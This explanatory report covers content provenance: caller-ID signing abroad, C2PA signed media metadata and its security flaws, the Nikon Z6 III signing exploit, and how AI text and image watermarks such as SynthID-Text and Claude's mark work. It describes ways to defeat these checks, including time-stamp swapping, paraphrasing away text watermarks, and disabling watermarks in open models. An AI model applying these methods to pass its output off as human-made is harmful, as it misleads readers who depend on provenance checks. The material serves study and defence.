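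Carriers usually reply that they can't listen to the calls they carry. A transit company liable for every scam might refuse all traffic from small providers, including the honest ones. Large carriers prefer action against the worst offenders. Verizon urged the FCC to aim its "anti-robocall firepower" at providers that abuse signing.

This reply is persuasive for a company in the middle of a route, which didn't choose the caller. It is much weaker for the company that signs with an A, because that company chose its customer, got paid, and stated that it had checked the number. The Lingo settlement was a penalty for that statement. But the money went to the government, and the case had drawn national attention. A provider that gives false As to ordinary scam calls has less reason to expect a penalty.

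### Countries that chose differently

Canada followed the United States and made signing mandatory from 30 November 2021. France also requires authentication, under a 2020 law, but it told carriers to cut off calls that fail, and they began doing so in October 2024. US carriers are allowed to deliver calls that fail authentication, and usually do.

In February 2024 Britain's regulator, Ofcom, decided not to go ahead with a call-signing scheme for the time being. Britain was still replacing its old telephone network, so signatures would have had the same gaps as in the United States for years. Ofcom turned instead to blocking calls that come from abroad but show a British number. This is cheaper and needs no certificates, because the carrier at the border can see where the call entered. The blocking has to make exceptions for British mobile customers who are travelling, and it does not stop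 spoofed calls made within the country.

China published its own caller identification standard in April 2024, effective that November. Wang and colleagues had predicted such a split, arguing that other countries were unlikely to trust certificate issuers approved in the United States and that the United States was just as unlikely to trust China's. Without a shared trust list, a foreign signature is of little use to a US carrier, and a call entering the country may get only a C attestation.

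Wang and colleagues proposed a way to verify caller ID without certificates. The recipient's phone sends a code to the displayed number, and the caller's phone has to return it. A caller spoofing someone else's number never receives the code. Their prototypes worked on landlines, mobiles and internet phones, but both people need the software, so an early user could verify almost no callers.

Chile changed the numbers that commercial callers use, rather than the phone technology. Since August 2025, these callers must use the prefix 600 if the customer already deals with them and 809 if the call is unsolicited, so people can decide whether to answer. Criminals will presumably ignore the rule, but telemarketers who follow it can't make their calls look like a neighbour's.

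Call volumes are weak evidence of which country chose best. Altwlkany and colleagues spent nine months recording calls to more than 100,000 unused phone numbers around the world, and compared 65 countries. The United States was by far the biggest target, even though its signing mandate is among the oldest. Robocallers may target countries where many people have money and speak a language the callers can use, so a country may get fewer robocalls more because of its size or language than because of its regulator.

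## Signed provenance metadata for media from 2019 to 2026

In 2019 Adobe founded the Content Authenticity Initiative to promote records of where pictures come from and how people have edited them. Project Origin, a separate effort by Microsoft, the BBC and other news organisations, was meant to let viewers tell whether a report came from the broadcaster named on it. Young and colleagues describe an early Microsoft prototype that certified news reports, videos and transcripts. The two efforts came together in C2PA in February 2021. AgentWiki lists C2PA's founding members as Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic.

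Both efforts began as ways for honest sources to prove that their material was real. Once AI image generators appeared, C2PA's standard also became a way to label their output. Version 1.2 of the specification, from October 2022, added a field for the content's source, where an AI tool can record that a trained model made the picture. According to IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft all attach C2PA records to their AI output.

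Google has since moved part of the way back to the original aim. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) cites research in which people who saw labels only on AI-generated pictures wrongly assumed that unlabelled pictures were not AI-generated. Google's Pixel 10 phones therefore sign every ordinary photograph too. The company wants viewers to distinguish media with a verifiable record from media without one, but most real photographs still have no record.

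### One photograph, from the shutter to the check

C2PA's guidance for developers gives the example of a newspaper that crops a photojournalist's picture and darkens its edges. If her camera supports C2PA, it goes through these steps when she takes the picture:

1. It writes a set of statements, called assertions. One says that the camera created the picture, and others give details such as the camera model.
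2. It hashes the image file and stores the hash as another assertion, which ties the record to this particular file.
3. It lists all the assertions, with a hash of each, in a short document called the claim.
4. It signs the claim with its private key and attaches its certificate.
5. If it can, it gets a time-stamp for the signature from a time-stamping authority, a service that vouches for the current time.
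6. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest and puts the manifest inside the image file.

As with DKIM, a forger can't change a statement and then replace its hash, because the signature covers the hashes.

An AI image generator goes through much the same steps but records a different source. Bray (2025) looked at the source field in several real files:

| Picture | Source recorded in the manifest |
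|---|---|
| Made with ChatGPT | trainedAlgorithmicMedia |
| Taken with a Pixel 10 | computationalCapture |
| Taken with a Pixel 10, then retouched with its Magic Eraser tool | compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia |

At the newspaper, the editing software adds a second manifest when it saves the cropped picture. This manifest identifies the original photograph as the parent and lists the crop and the darkened edges. The software hashes the new file and signs with its own key, and the camera's manifest stays in the file. The list of edits can be very detailed. In Bray's example of a Leica photograph edited in Adobe Lightroom, it includes a sharpness setting of 52.

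Once a picture has been cropped, a reader's checking tool can compare only the newest manifest with it, because the camera's hash was for the uncropped version. The tool can still check the camera's signature, but the reader has to trust that the editing software started from the picture the camera signed and listed every change.

The specification defines three grades of result. A manifest is "well-formed" if it follows the format's rules. It is "valid" if the signature also verifies and falls within the certificate's lifetime, and the tool has found no revocation. It is "trusted" if the certificate also comes from an issuer on the tool's trust list. The last grade matters because a forger can issue himself a certificate and produce a valid manifest.

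### What the hash leaves out

The manifest contains the hash and is itself part of the file, so the camera can't hash the whole finished file. It reserves a space for the manifest, hashes everything around it, and records where the gap begins and how long it is. C2PA calls this gap an exclusion range. The signer could instead list the parts that the hash covers, but C2PA's guidance warns that an attacker could then add visible content outside those parts without breaking the match.

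Since version 2.2 (May 2025), signers can also exclude ordinary metadata from the hash. This lets a photographer remove her location before publishing without breaking the signature, which could protect her or the people she photographed. Golaszewski and colleagues used the same exclusion to give a Pixel picture a false location. DKIM makes a similar compromise by letting a signer leave the end of an email unprotected so that a mailing list can add a footer. Golaszewski and colleagues would instead protect the whole file and use additional signatures to handle deletions.

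### Who may sign

Early versions of C2PA let people and organisations sign manifests. Version 2.0, from January 2024, restricted signing to hardware and software, and introduced an official trust list of certificate issuers. The signature on a newspaper's picture therefore identifies a camera or an editing program, much as a STIR/SHAKEN signature identifies a phone company and not the caller. A newspaper that wants its own name on the picture adds a separate identity statement with a second certificate. IPTC says this second certificate costs hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, and keeps a list of verified news publishers that tools can check the certificate against.

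Before the official list, tools used an interim one, which C2PA froze on 1 January 2026. To get a certificate from an issuer on the official list, a product must now go through C2PA's conformance programme. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* explains that applicants sign a legal agreement, submit diagrams and documents about the product's security, and answer questions from the programme's staff. Products that sign media get one of two assurance levels, which the issuer writes into the certificate. Level 2 has stricter requirements, including hardware-backed protection.

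The C2PA conformance programme relies heavily on applicants' own statements. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) says that the first phase let companies declare their own compliance, because audits were complex and C2PA wanted to start quickly. Golaszewski and colleagues found that the programme examined neither a product's source code nor its behaviour, and set no security requirements for the tools that check the metadata.

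A camera maker can't raise the assurance level in its certificate by itself, whereas a phone company decides whether each of its own calls gets an A. That difference is useful, but the level describes only how well the product protects its signing process.

### The April 2026 security analysis

Golaszewski and colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one at the US National Security Agency, published the first comprehensive independent analysis of C2PA's security. They tested checking tools and used formal methods to model the protocol mathematically and search for ways an attacker could make honest parties disagree. They consider the cryptography well proven and find the faults in how C2PA combines its parts.

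The camera's signature protects the picture and the time-stamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the time-stamp, so anyone can remove it and attach a new one for the same signature. The tools display the new date without a warning. An honest time-stamping authority vouches only for the current time, so a forger who uses one can make an old picture look newer but not older. For example, a photograph of last year's riot could appear to date from this week if the camera's certificate is still in force. Golaszewski and colleagues suggest putting time-stamped evidence inside the data that the camera signs.

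The dispute over revocation is partly about privacy. C2PA lets a checking tool query the issuer online to find out whether a certificate has been revoked, but the query can reveal that someone is looking at a file signed with that certificate. Pixel phones use a new certificate for each photograph, so a query about one would point to a single picture. The tool could avoid this by downloading a list of all revoked certificates and searching it privately, as Golaszewski and colleagues recommend, but C2PA's specification forbids such lists. C2PA also lets the signer obtain the certificate's status when signing and include it in the file. This protects the viewer's privacy but can't warn anyone about a flaw discovered later.

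Some credentials stop working with age. Under the specification, tools can check a signature with a trusted time-stamp indefinitely, even after the certificate expires, but time-stamps are optional. A picture from a pilot programme at the Arizona Secretary of State's office passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

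According to the analysis, C2PA fails to meet even its own security claims and isn't ready for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. UMBC's milder notice of a talk by Golaszewski says that C2PA makes changes to the signed statements detectable, but that this is not enough to verify where a picture came from. The two assessments seem to differ mostly because of revoked certificates. A changed statement breaks the signature unless someone has misused a signing key, in which case a tool that doesn't check for revoked certificates will accept whatever that person signs. A picture editor should not rely on a valid signature for a picture that someone has a strong motive to fake.

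### What C2PA has fixed

Golaszewski and colleagues say version 2.3 of the specification adopted some of their suggestions. Tools had disagreed partly because a manifest didn't record which version of the rules its signer had followed. Version 2.3 lets the signer record this. It also lets editing software record which trust list it used to check an earlier manifest, and it clarifies how tools should handle responses about revocation. However, both records are optional, and the same release extended exclusion ranges to another type of hash. Version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their concerns, according to Golaszewski and colleagues.

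C2PA does not appear to have published a point-by-point reply by December 2026. IPTC, which promotes the standard to newsrooms, came closest in July, when it wrote that recent versions had dealt with problems in early ones, for example by requiring secure time-stamps, and that the US standards institute NIST and the "Five Eyes" intelligence agencies had reviewed the technology. A time-stamp requirement would help with expired certificates but would not stop anyone from swapping the time-stamp. Readers weighing that review may also want to consider that a researcher from the NSA, one of the Five Eyes agencies, worked on the critique.

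### The flying pug

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025, mainly for media organisations and creators who needed a high level of trust. Owners could request a certificate through Nikon's cloud service and load it into the camera.

Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera would sign pictures it had not taken. The flaw was in the multiple-exposure mode, which combines several frames into one picture. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how he first obtained a signature for a photograph from a camera without a certificate. He then did the same for an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner:

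1. He converted the AI picture into Nikon's own raw image format.
2. He inserted the result into a raw file from a second Z6 III, which had no certificate.
3. He used multiple-exposure mode on the camera with the certificate, which signed the pug as its own work.

The signed picture was an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of a screen. Horshack didn't need the private key because he had found a way to make the camera sign material he chose, much as phishers had got Google's mail system to sign their text a few months earlier.

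Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. This stopped new owners from getting certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing as long as its owner didn't connect it to Nikon's cloud. Later that month, Nikon emailed its users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued, which meant that honest photographers, as well as Horshack, would lose their proof. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November.

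The revocation had little effect on people checking pictures because the standard C2PA software could look for revoked certificates but didn't do so by default. When Horshack turned the check on, his pictures failed, as they should have. He asked the developers of the widely used c2patool to make the check the default, and told PetaPixel that Nikon had done "everything they possibly could".

In 2026, Adobe's Inspect still accepted the signature on the pug image, but Verifieddit rejected it. Both tools had passed C2PA's conformance programme. Nikon's signing service was still off that August, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026).

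The pug's signature resembles the A-level attestation that Lingo Telecom gave to calls imitating President Biden. In both cases a company had the right to sign and the signature verified, but what it attested was false. But unlike Lingo, Nikon earned nothing from the false signature, and it had a reputation with news photographers to protect, which may be why it acted within days.

### Secure hardware in cameras and phones

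Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera or recorder cannot produce high-confidence results. A forger who owns the camera can take it apart, study its software and try as many attacks as he likes, but an AI company can sign its output on its own servers, which users can't open up. A capture credential is therefore easier to fake than an AI company's mark, and it is the credential that someone passing off an invented scene as real wants.

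Young and colleagues recommend building secure enclaves into the hardware of cameras and phones. An enclave is a protected area that runs sensitive code and keeps keys out of reach of the rest of the device. They also want certificates to reflect how secure the device is, and checking tools to display results so that people don't rely too much on those from less secure devices.

The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* reports that the Pixel 10 was the first device to reach Level 2. Lynch and Hanna explain that a security chip creates and stores the phone's signing keys. Before issuing a certificate, Google's servers check that the request comes from a genuine phone running approved software and the right camera app. The phone also keeps a protected clock that its owner can't change, so it can time-stamp pictures offline if the phone has stayed on since the clock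 last synchronised.

Horshack never had Nikon's key, so protecting it better would not have stopped him. The signing system also has to check that the image came from the sensor. Even then, someone can photograph an image on a good screen, and it will pass that check. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* records depth information, which helps show that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat display, though a staged scene would still pass.

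### Manifests that get lost

The software engineer Sean Goedecke notes that a picture sent as a Facebook message and then downloaded no longer has its manifest. Platforms often shrink or recompress uploads, and many save the new version without the old metadata. Older telephone circuits drop a call's token in much the same way.

A manifest is also harder to pass along than a telephone token. A phone company can copy the token into a new call because the phone numbers stay the same, but a manifest copied onto a recompressed picture would no longer match the picture's hash. The platform would have to sign a new manifest that named the upload as the parent. Goedecke adds that manifests add tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file, which costs a lot of money at the scale of a social network.

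C2PA's counterpart to the phone industry's online databases is a repository where a publisher can store a copy of the manifest. A tool can retrieve that copy using an invisible watermark in the picture or a fingerprint, which is a summary of the picture's appearance that survives small changes. Fingerprints can match the wrong picture, so C2PA recommends that a person compare the two pictures. IPTC warns that these repositories can be expensive to maintain.

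Some publishers may also remove the camera's manifest on purpose. A full history can reveal where a photographer was or whom she met, and tools for deleting only the sensitive parts are not yet widespread. IPTC therefore advises newsrooms to strip all earlier manifests and add a new one under the publisher's name. Readers can then no longer check the camera's signature and have to trust the publisher's account of the picture. Mailing lists did something similar when they replaced the sender's address in the From line with their own.

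### Which devices and programs support it

The following products could sign pictures, or had been able to, by December 2026:

| Maker | Products | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Leica | High-end cameras | Built in, using a dedicated chip |
| Sony | Some Alpha and FX cameras, and a camcorder | News organisations, and individual photographers since December 2026 |
| Canon | EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II | News organisations, since May 2026 |
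| Nikon | Z6 III | Suspended since September 2025 |
| Google | Pixel 10 phones | Every JPEG photograph, automatically |
| Samsung | Galaxy S25 phones | Pictures edited with AI |

Most camera makers began with news organisations, which have a reason to prove their pictures are real and staff to manage certificates. Canon (2026) started in Europe, the Middle East and Africa with a system that issues certificates, applies time-stamps and checks a picture's history. According to The Phoblographer, Leica uses a dedicated chip, while most other makers use firmware.

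According to *Sony Electronics Expands Its Camera Authenticity Solution to Photographers* (Pageau, 2026), Sony opened its service to individual photographers on 2 December 2026. The signing licence costs $24.99 a year and covers only still pictures. Photographers can also upload a picture to Sony and get a web report on how they took and edited it. One report a month is free, and a plan with 30 costs $7.99 a month. Photographers can paste a link to the report into a social media post, which lets viewers check the picture even if the platform has removed the manifest. But viewers have to click the link, and someone can repost the picture without it.

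An edited picture keeps its history only if the editing software supports C2PA too. Adobe has added support to Photoshop, Lightroom and Premiere. Fotoware, a Norwegian company that makes software for museums and other organisations to manage their picture collections, added it in September 2026, according to blooloop's *Fotoware launches Content Authenticity for complete C2PA support in the DAM* (2026). France Télévisions signs the video file of its daily news broadcast. Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard added live video, but IPTC wrote in July 2026 that companies had demonstrated it and nobody was yet using it in regular broadcasts.

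## Watermarks in AI output from 2022 to 2026

OpenAI began attaching C2PA manifests to its DALL·E 3 pictures in 2024. In May 2026 it also began embedding SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind, in the pictures. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) attributes the change to how easily manifests get lost. OpenAI added SynthID to audio in July.

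A watermark holds much less information than a manifest, sometimes only an ID number or a yes-or-no signal, but it can remain after a website discards the metadata.

Metadata is even easier to lose with text. A PDF or an Office document can carry a manifest, but Edwards (2026) points out in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* that copying a paragraph into an email leaves the manifest behind. Plain text can be marked only through the choice of words.

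### The green list

A language model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, then uses a random number to pick one. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, "overcast" and "grey" are both likely and "sugary" is not. The choice between "overcast" and "grey" makes little difference to the reader, and a text watermark uses the many choices like it.

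The simplest method is the green list, one of two that Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, explains for general readers. It works like this:

1. The AI company picks a secret key.
2. Before each word, its software combines the key with the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into a green half and a red half. The division looks random and changes with the preceding word.
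3. The software makes the green words somewhat more likely, and the model then picks a word as usual.
4. To check a text later, the company uses the key to recreate the division for each word, and counts the green words.

Someone who writes without the key will use about half green words by chance. In 200 words, that means about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or √50, which is about 7. Suppose a passage has 130 green words:

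z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

The count is 4.2 standard deviations above what chance predicts. Only about one unmarked passage in 90,000 would score that high.

A 25-word passage with the same 65 percent of green words has a z of only 1.5, which about one in 15 unmarked passages would reach. At a fixed share of green words, z grows with the square root of the length, so doubling z takes four times as much text. A passage that is 65 percent green needs about 180 words to reach a z of 4.

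This calculation assumes that the colours of words in unmarked text are independent, like coin tosses. A text that repeats a phrase breaks that assumption, because the phrase gets the same colours each time.

The company must also choose the score that counts as a detection. If it accepts false alarms on 1 percent of unmarked texts, a university that checks 10,000 essays written without AI will wrongly flag about 100 of them. A stricter threshold would wrongly flag fewer essays but miss more of the marked ones.

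The green list makes the model use less likely words slightly more often than it would without the watermark. Suppose the model gives "grey" a 90 percent chance and "overcast" 10 percent, and the software multiplies the weight of green words by four. Averaged over all the ways of colouring the two words, the chance of "grey" falls to about 87 percent.

### Aaronson's proposal and SynthID-Text

In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, proposed a watermark that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. It replaces the random number used to make each choice with one computed from the key.

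For each candidate word, the software uses the key and the preceding words to compute a number, r, between 0 and 1. It raises r to the power 1/p, where p is the model's probability for that word, and picks the word with the highest result. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and an r of 0.5, while "grey" has a probability of 0.4 and an r of 0.8. The results are 0.32 for "overcast" and 0.57 for "grey", so the software picks "grey". The values of r change with the preceding words, and over many such choices the software still picks "overcast" 60 percent of the time.

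The detector calculates r for each word in the text. In unmarked text, r averages 0.5. In marked text, it averages 1/(1 + p), where p is the probability the model gave the chosen word. That average is 0.67 for a word with a 50 percent chance, but barely above 0.5 for one with a 99 percent chance. The watermark is therefore weaker for more predictable words and almost absent when the model had no real choice.

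This method makes the output less varied. With the same key and preceding words, the software always picks the same next word, so a user who asks a question twice may get the same answer. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a watermark of this type that uses several hidden sets of keys to restore some of the variety.

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, picks each word through a tournament:

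1. The software draws several candidates using the model's normal probabilities. A likely word may come up more than once.
2. The key and the preceding words give each candidate a score of 0 or 1.
3. The candidates meet in pairs. The higher score wins, and a random choice settles ties.
4. The winners get new scores for the next round, and this continues until one word is left.

Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a 50 percent chance, and the tournament has one round with two candidates. If the key gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0, "overcast" wins unless both candidates are "grey", so its chance rises to 75 percent. The scores vary with the preceding words, and "grey" gets the higher score as often as "overcast" does, so over many choices each word still comes up half the time. SynthID-Text therefore preserves the model's probabilities only on average. For any one key and set of preceding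 words, the probabilities change, and someone with the key can detect the change.

Google tested whether the watermark affected quality by applying it to part of Gemini's traffic. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference between marked and unmarked answers, and human raters who compared the two side by side saw no difference in quality.

### Claude's watermark

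Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (14 August 2026) announced that new Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic compares the method to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game feels the same to the players, but anyone who knows pi and later sees the list of moves can work out their source.

The strength of the mark depends on how many words Claude was free to choose:

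| Text | Words that can carry the mark |
|---|---|
| A long essay by Claude | Many |
| A short reply by Claude | Few |
| A factual sentence, such as one naming Newton's *Principia Mathematica* | Few, since only "Mathematica" can follow "Principia" |
| Computer code | Few, mostly in the comments |
| A person's essay after Claude has corrected the grammar | Only the corrections |
| A person's essay that Claude has translated | All of them |

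A positive result means Claude was probably involved at some point. It doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it, and it doesn't identify the user. A negative result doesn't show that a person wrote the text. The text may be too short or too heavily edited for the detector to find a watermark, or it may come from another company's model.

Some users objected that the mark could make their own work look machine-made. If a novelist wrote a book in Norwegian and had Claude translate it into English, the published translation would be fully marked. Someone who took a plot from Claude but wrote the book in her own words would publish an unmarked text. Edwards sympathizes but thinks the fault lies with people who read too much into a mark. She compares it to a car's registration, which identifies the keeper but not who was driving at the time of an accident.

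Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it had no reliable way to limit it to the European Union, whose rules prompted it. By late 2026 the mark also covered older models, back to Claude Opus 3. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that some of these older models may not carry the mark reliably if a customer changes their sampling settings.

### Why only the key holder can check

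With DKIM, the sender signs an email with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. The text watermarks described here use a single secret key both to make the mark and to find it. If Anthropic published its key, anyone could test a text for Claude's mark but could also put the mark on text that Claude did not generate. Publishing the method without the key is safer. Google has released its text watermarking code (InfoQ, 2026), but the code is of limited use to outsiders without the key that Gemini uses.

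A public detector is risky even if the key stays secret, because an attacker can submit many samples and learn about the watermark from the results. Young and colleagues advise companies to take precautions, such as using several watermarks or separate keys, before making a detector public.

Anthropic has opened its text detector to selected organisations, including regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers and researchers. OpenAI limits its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, though anyone can use its checker for pictures and audio.

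Because watermark keys are secret, a person who receives a suspicious letter can't test it. They also wouldn't know which company to ask, since Claude's key can't identify text from Gemini. A DKIM signature identifies the signing domain, and the DNS supplies the key, so outsiders could check the leaked Podesta emails without anyone's permission. A reporter with a leaked memo that Claude may have written, by contrast, would have to rely on Anthropic's answer. But secrecy also protects ordinary writers, because a stranger who obtains their private drafts can't test them for AI use.

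### What editing does to a text watermark

OpenAI had a text watermark by 2024 but did not use it in ChatGPT. According to The Decoder (2024), the company said getting round its detector was "trivial" and the tool might unfairly affect people who use ChatGPT to improve their English. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, add that OpenAI reportedly feared people would use ChatGPT less. OpenAI had a commercial reason not to mark its customers' text, much as a phone company has one not to give its customers' calls a low grade.

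OpenAI changed its approach in October 2026, after the EU rules took effect. Its new text watermarking method, textGrain, lets engineers limit how much the watermark restricts the model's choice of words. OpenAI is turning it on by default for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the European Union, and business customers elsewhere can opt in. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking an early technology "with significant limitations".

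OpenAI's own tests support that description. The results below are for a detector allowed to wrongly flag 1 percent of unmarked texts. The results for unedited psychology passages come from Rijo (2026), *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Those for the editing test come from 樊 (2026), *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a Chinese newspaper article. 400 tokens is about 300 English words.

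| Passage | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Psychology, 200 tokens | about 80% |
| Psychology, 400 tokens | about 95% |
| Editing test, 400 tokens, unchanged | 92% |
| Editing test, 10 percent of words replaced with synonyms | 66% |
| Editing test, 25 percent of words replaced with synonyms | 17% |

The detector scores each word using the words before it, so replacing one word also disturbs the scores of the words that follow. Edits therefore damage the watermark more than the share of changed words suggests. OpenAI found much lower detection rates for mathematics, where the model has fewer words to choose from.

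Mistral reports detecting 91 to 95 percent of its marked texts, with false alarms on 0.1 percent of unmarked ones. That false-alarm threshold is much stricter than OpenAI's, but the results depend on the length and subject of the texts as well as the method, so they don't show which watermark is better.

*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* reports more encouraging results. After people had thoroughly paraphrased marked text, the watermark was still detectable in 800 tokens on average, with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. Paraphrased text tends to keep short runs of the original wording, and these add up in a long document. The study used a green-list watermark, which can shift the model's word choices more strongly than a method that preserves the average probabilities.

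Young and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing can defeat every text watermark to some degree. They cite a 2025 test of SynthID-Text by Han, Li and colleagues, and *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), in which Hanlin Zhang, Benjamin Edelman and colleagues prove a limit on watermarks for any kind of AI output.

The 2023 proof is about "strong" watermarks, which an attacker with realistic computing power can't erase without making the content noticeably worse. It shows that such watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. The attacker must be able to tell whether an altered version is still as good as the original, and he must have a way of altering the content that often preserves its quality and can eventually reach many different good versions. He doesn't need the key or any knowledge of how the watermark works.

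Both assumptions are reasonable for an ordinary essay, which has many equally good wordings. They are less reasonable for a text with only a few good versions, but the watermark is weak in such a text anyway. Other researchers have proved that a watermark can resist removal if the attacker has a less accurate way to judge text quality than the model provides. This may protect a watermark from someone with poor tools, but the condition is less likely to hold as good models become easier to get.

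A mark that a determined person can remove may still be useful. Edwards expects most people to leave an automatic mark in place, while unscrupulous people will evade it. The marks would then identify a lot of harmless AI text and miss much of the deceptive text. She compares this to the "hopeless history" of laws that required spammers to label their mail.

### Watermarks in pictures

Many image watermarks use one neural network, the encoder, to make tiny changes to the pixels and another, the decoder, to read them. Meta's Pixel Seal hides 256 bits this way. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) used Pixel Seal in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* and counted the mark as present if at least 75 percent of the bits matched.

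If the bits behave like independent coin tosses, an unmarked picture should match about 128 of the 256 bits by chance, with a standard deviation of 8. The threshold of 192 bits is 8 standard deviations above that, so far fewer than one in a trillion unmarked pictures would reach it by chance. A single picture can carry a much clearer signal than a paragraph of text.

Nemecek and colleagues also compressed their pictures, cropped them, or simulated a screenshot, and could still detect the watermark reliably. Deliberate attacks are harder to withstand. Young and colleagues cite a 2024 research contest whose winning entry removed almost all the invisible watermarks it faced with little visible damage.

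### Forged marks and open models

An attacker may also want to add an AI company's watermark to a genuine photograph, so that the company's detector wrongly indicates that its tool made the picture. Young and colleagues consider this difficult but possible, especially if the attacker has figured out how the watermarking system works. Forging a DKIM signature, by contrast, would require the domain's private key.

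Some AI models carry no watermark. The developer of an open-weight model publishes it for anyone to download and run. Watermarking is usually a separate step in the software that runs the model, so users can turn it off. Stable Diffusion XL, a popular image generator, comes with a watermarking step, which Nemecek and colleagues switched off so that it wouldn't interfere with their own watermark. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about other safeguards, such as refusal rules and usage logs, which a company can enforce on its own servers but not on someone else's computer.

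Meta had counted more than a billion downloads of its open Llama models by March 2025. A law can require websites that host such models to offer only versions that mark their output, but it can't restore the marking in copies that people have already downloaded and changed. Researchers have tried building the watermark into the model's weights so that users can't simply switch it off, but a user can still retrain the model or choose another one.

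Many commercial tools also fail to mark their output adequately. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey that found adequate watermarking in only 38 percent of AI image generators and signed metadata like C2PA's in 18 percent.

Investigators can check unmarked content with software that looks for typical traces of AI generation. Young and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's own detectors are correct about 95 percent of the time on output from known generators, if nobody has tried to fool them. Ready-made detectors do much worse. A better detector's remaining errors can be more harmful, because people have more reason to trust its results.

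### When a manifest and a watermark conflict

A checking tool may find a manifest, a watermark, both or neither:

| Manifest | AI watermark | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, and records an AI source | Found | AI made the picture |
| Valid, and records no AI source | Found | The two signals conflict |
| Valid, and records no AI source | Not found | The manifest is the only evidence |
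| Missing or invalid | Found | AI was probably involved, but the history is unknown |
| Missing or invalid | Not found | Nothing either way |

In March 2026 Nemecek and colleagues showed how easily the conflict in the second row can arise. They signed 500 watermarked AI pictures with a manifest that recorded an edit in a photo program and omitted the field for an AI source, as the C2PA specification allows. The signature verified and the detector found the watermark. A tool that checked only the manifest would have missed the AI origin, and the researchers knew of no tool in use that compared the manifest with the watermark.

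Their demonstration is limited because they signed with a certificate they had issued to themselves. A C2PA tool would therefore grade the manifest as valid but not as trusted. To get a trusted grade, a forger would need an approved product to sign the incomplete record. The flying pug from Nikon's camera shows that an approved product can sign a false record.

Nemecek and colleagues then built a checker that reads both signals. It correctly classified all 3,500 test pictures, including compressed and cropped ones. They knew what to look for because they had added the watermark themselves. A newspaper would need access to many AI companies' detectors.

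A conflict also doesn't show which signal is wrong. An AI picture with a misleading manifest gives the same result as a genuine photograph with a forged watermark. Both signals may be accurate if a photographer used an AI tool to remove a lamppost and her editing software didn't record the edit.

Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" for attacks that make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. One example is their news photograph from the opening section, which was trivially edited with an AI tool. If the tool adds a watermark, a checker that reads only the watermark can't distinguish that photograph from an invented scene. Young and colleagues point out that people already use the results of AI checks to dismiss authentic pictures.

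### A watermark that points to a manifest

Young and colleagues propose that AI companies use watermarks to lead to stored manifests, as C2PA's repositories allow:

1. The AI company's servers generate a picture and put an ID number in its watermark.
2. They hash the marked picture, sign a manifest, attach it, and store a copy under the ID number.
3. A website removes the attached manifest.
4. A checking tool reads the ID number from the watermark and fetches the stored manifest.
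5. The tool hashes the picture and compares the result with the hash in the manifest.

If the hashes match, the tool can show the picture's full history, including which part AI changed. This helps against the reversal attack on the news photograph. It also exposes a watermark that someone copied from another picture, because the ID number leads to a manifest with the wrong hash.

Young and colleagues listed 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. Only 20 justified high confidence, and in each of those the picture either still had a valid, matching manifest or had a watermark that led to a stored one. The researchers advise public checking tools to consider showing only these results and leaving weaker evidence to forensic investigators.

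The hash has to match exactly, which is a serious limitation on social media. If a platform removes the manifest but doesn't change the picture, the watermark can restore the whole record. If the platform also shrinks or recompresses the picture, the watermark may still lead to the right manifest, but the tool can no longer confirm that the company signed this picture. Under Young and colleagues' advice, a public tool would then show no result, even if the platform's compression was the only change.

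## Social media platforms and voluntary labelling from 2024 to mid-2026

In February 2024 Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said the company was building tools to find the "AI generated" information that other companies' software put in picture files. IPTC reported that the tools would look for it in both C2PA manifests and ordinary photo metadata. This would let Facebook and Instagram label pictures made with other companies' generators.

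YouTube required creators to disclose AI-generated material that a viewer could easily mistake for a real person, place or event (*How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*). It exempted cartoons and obvious fantasy.

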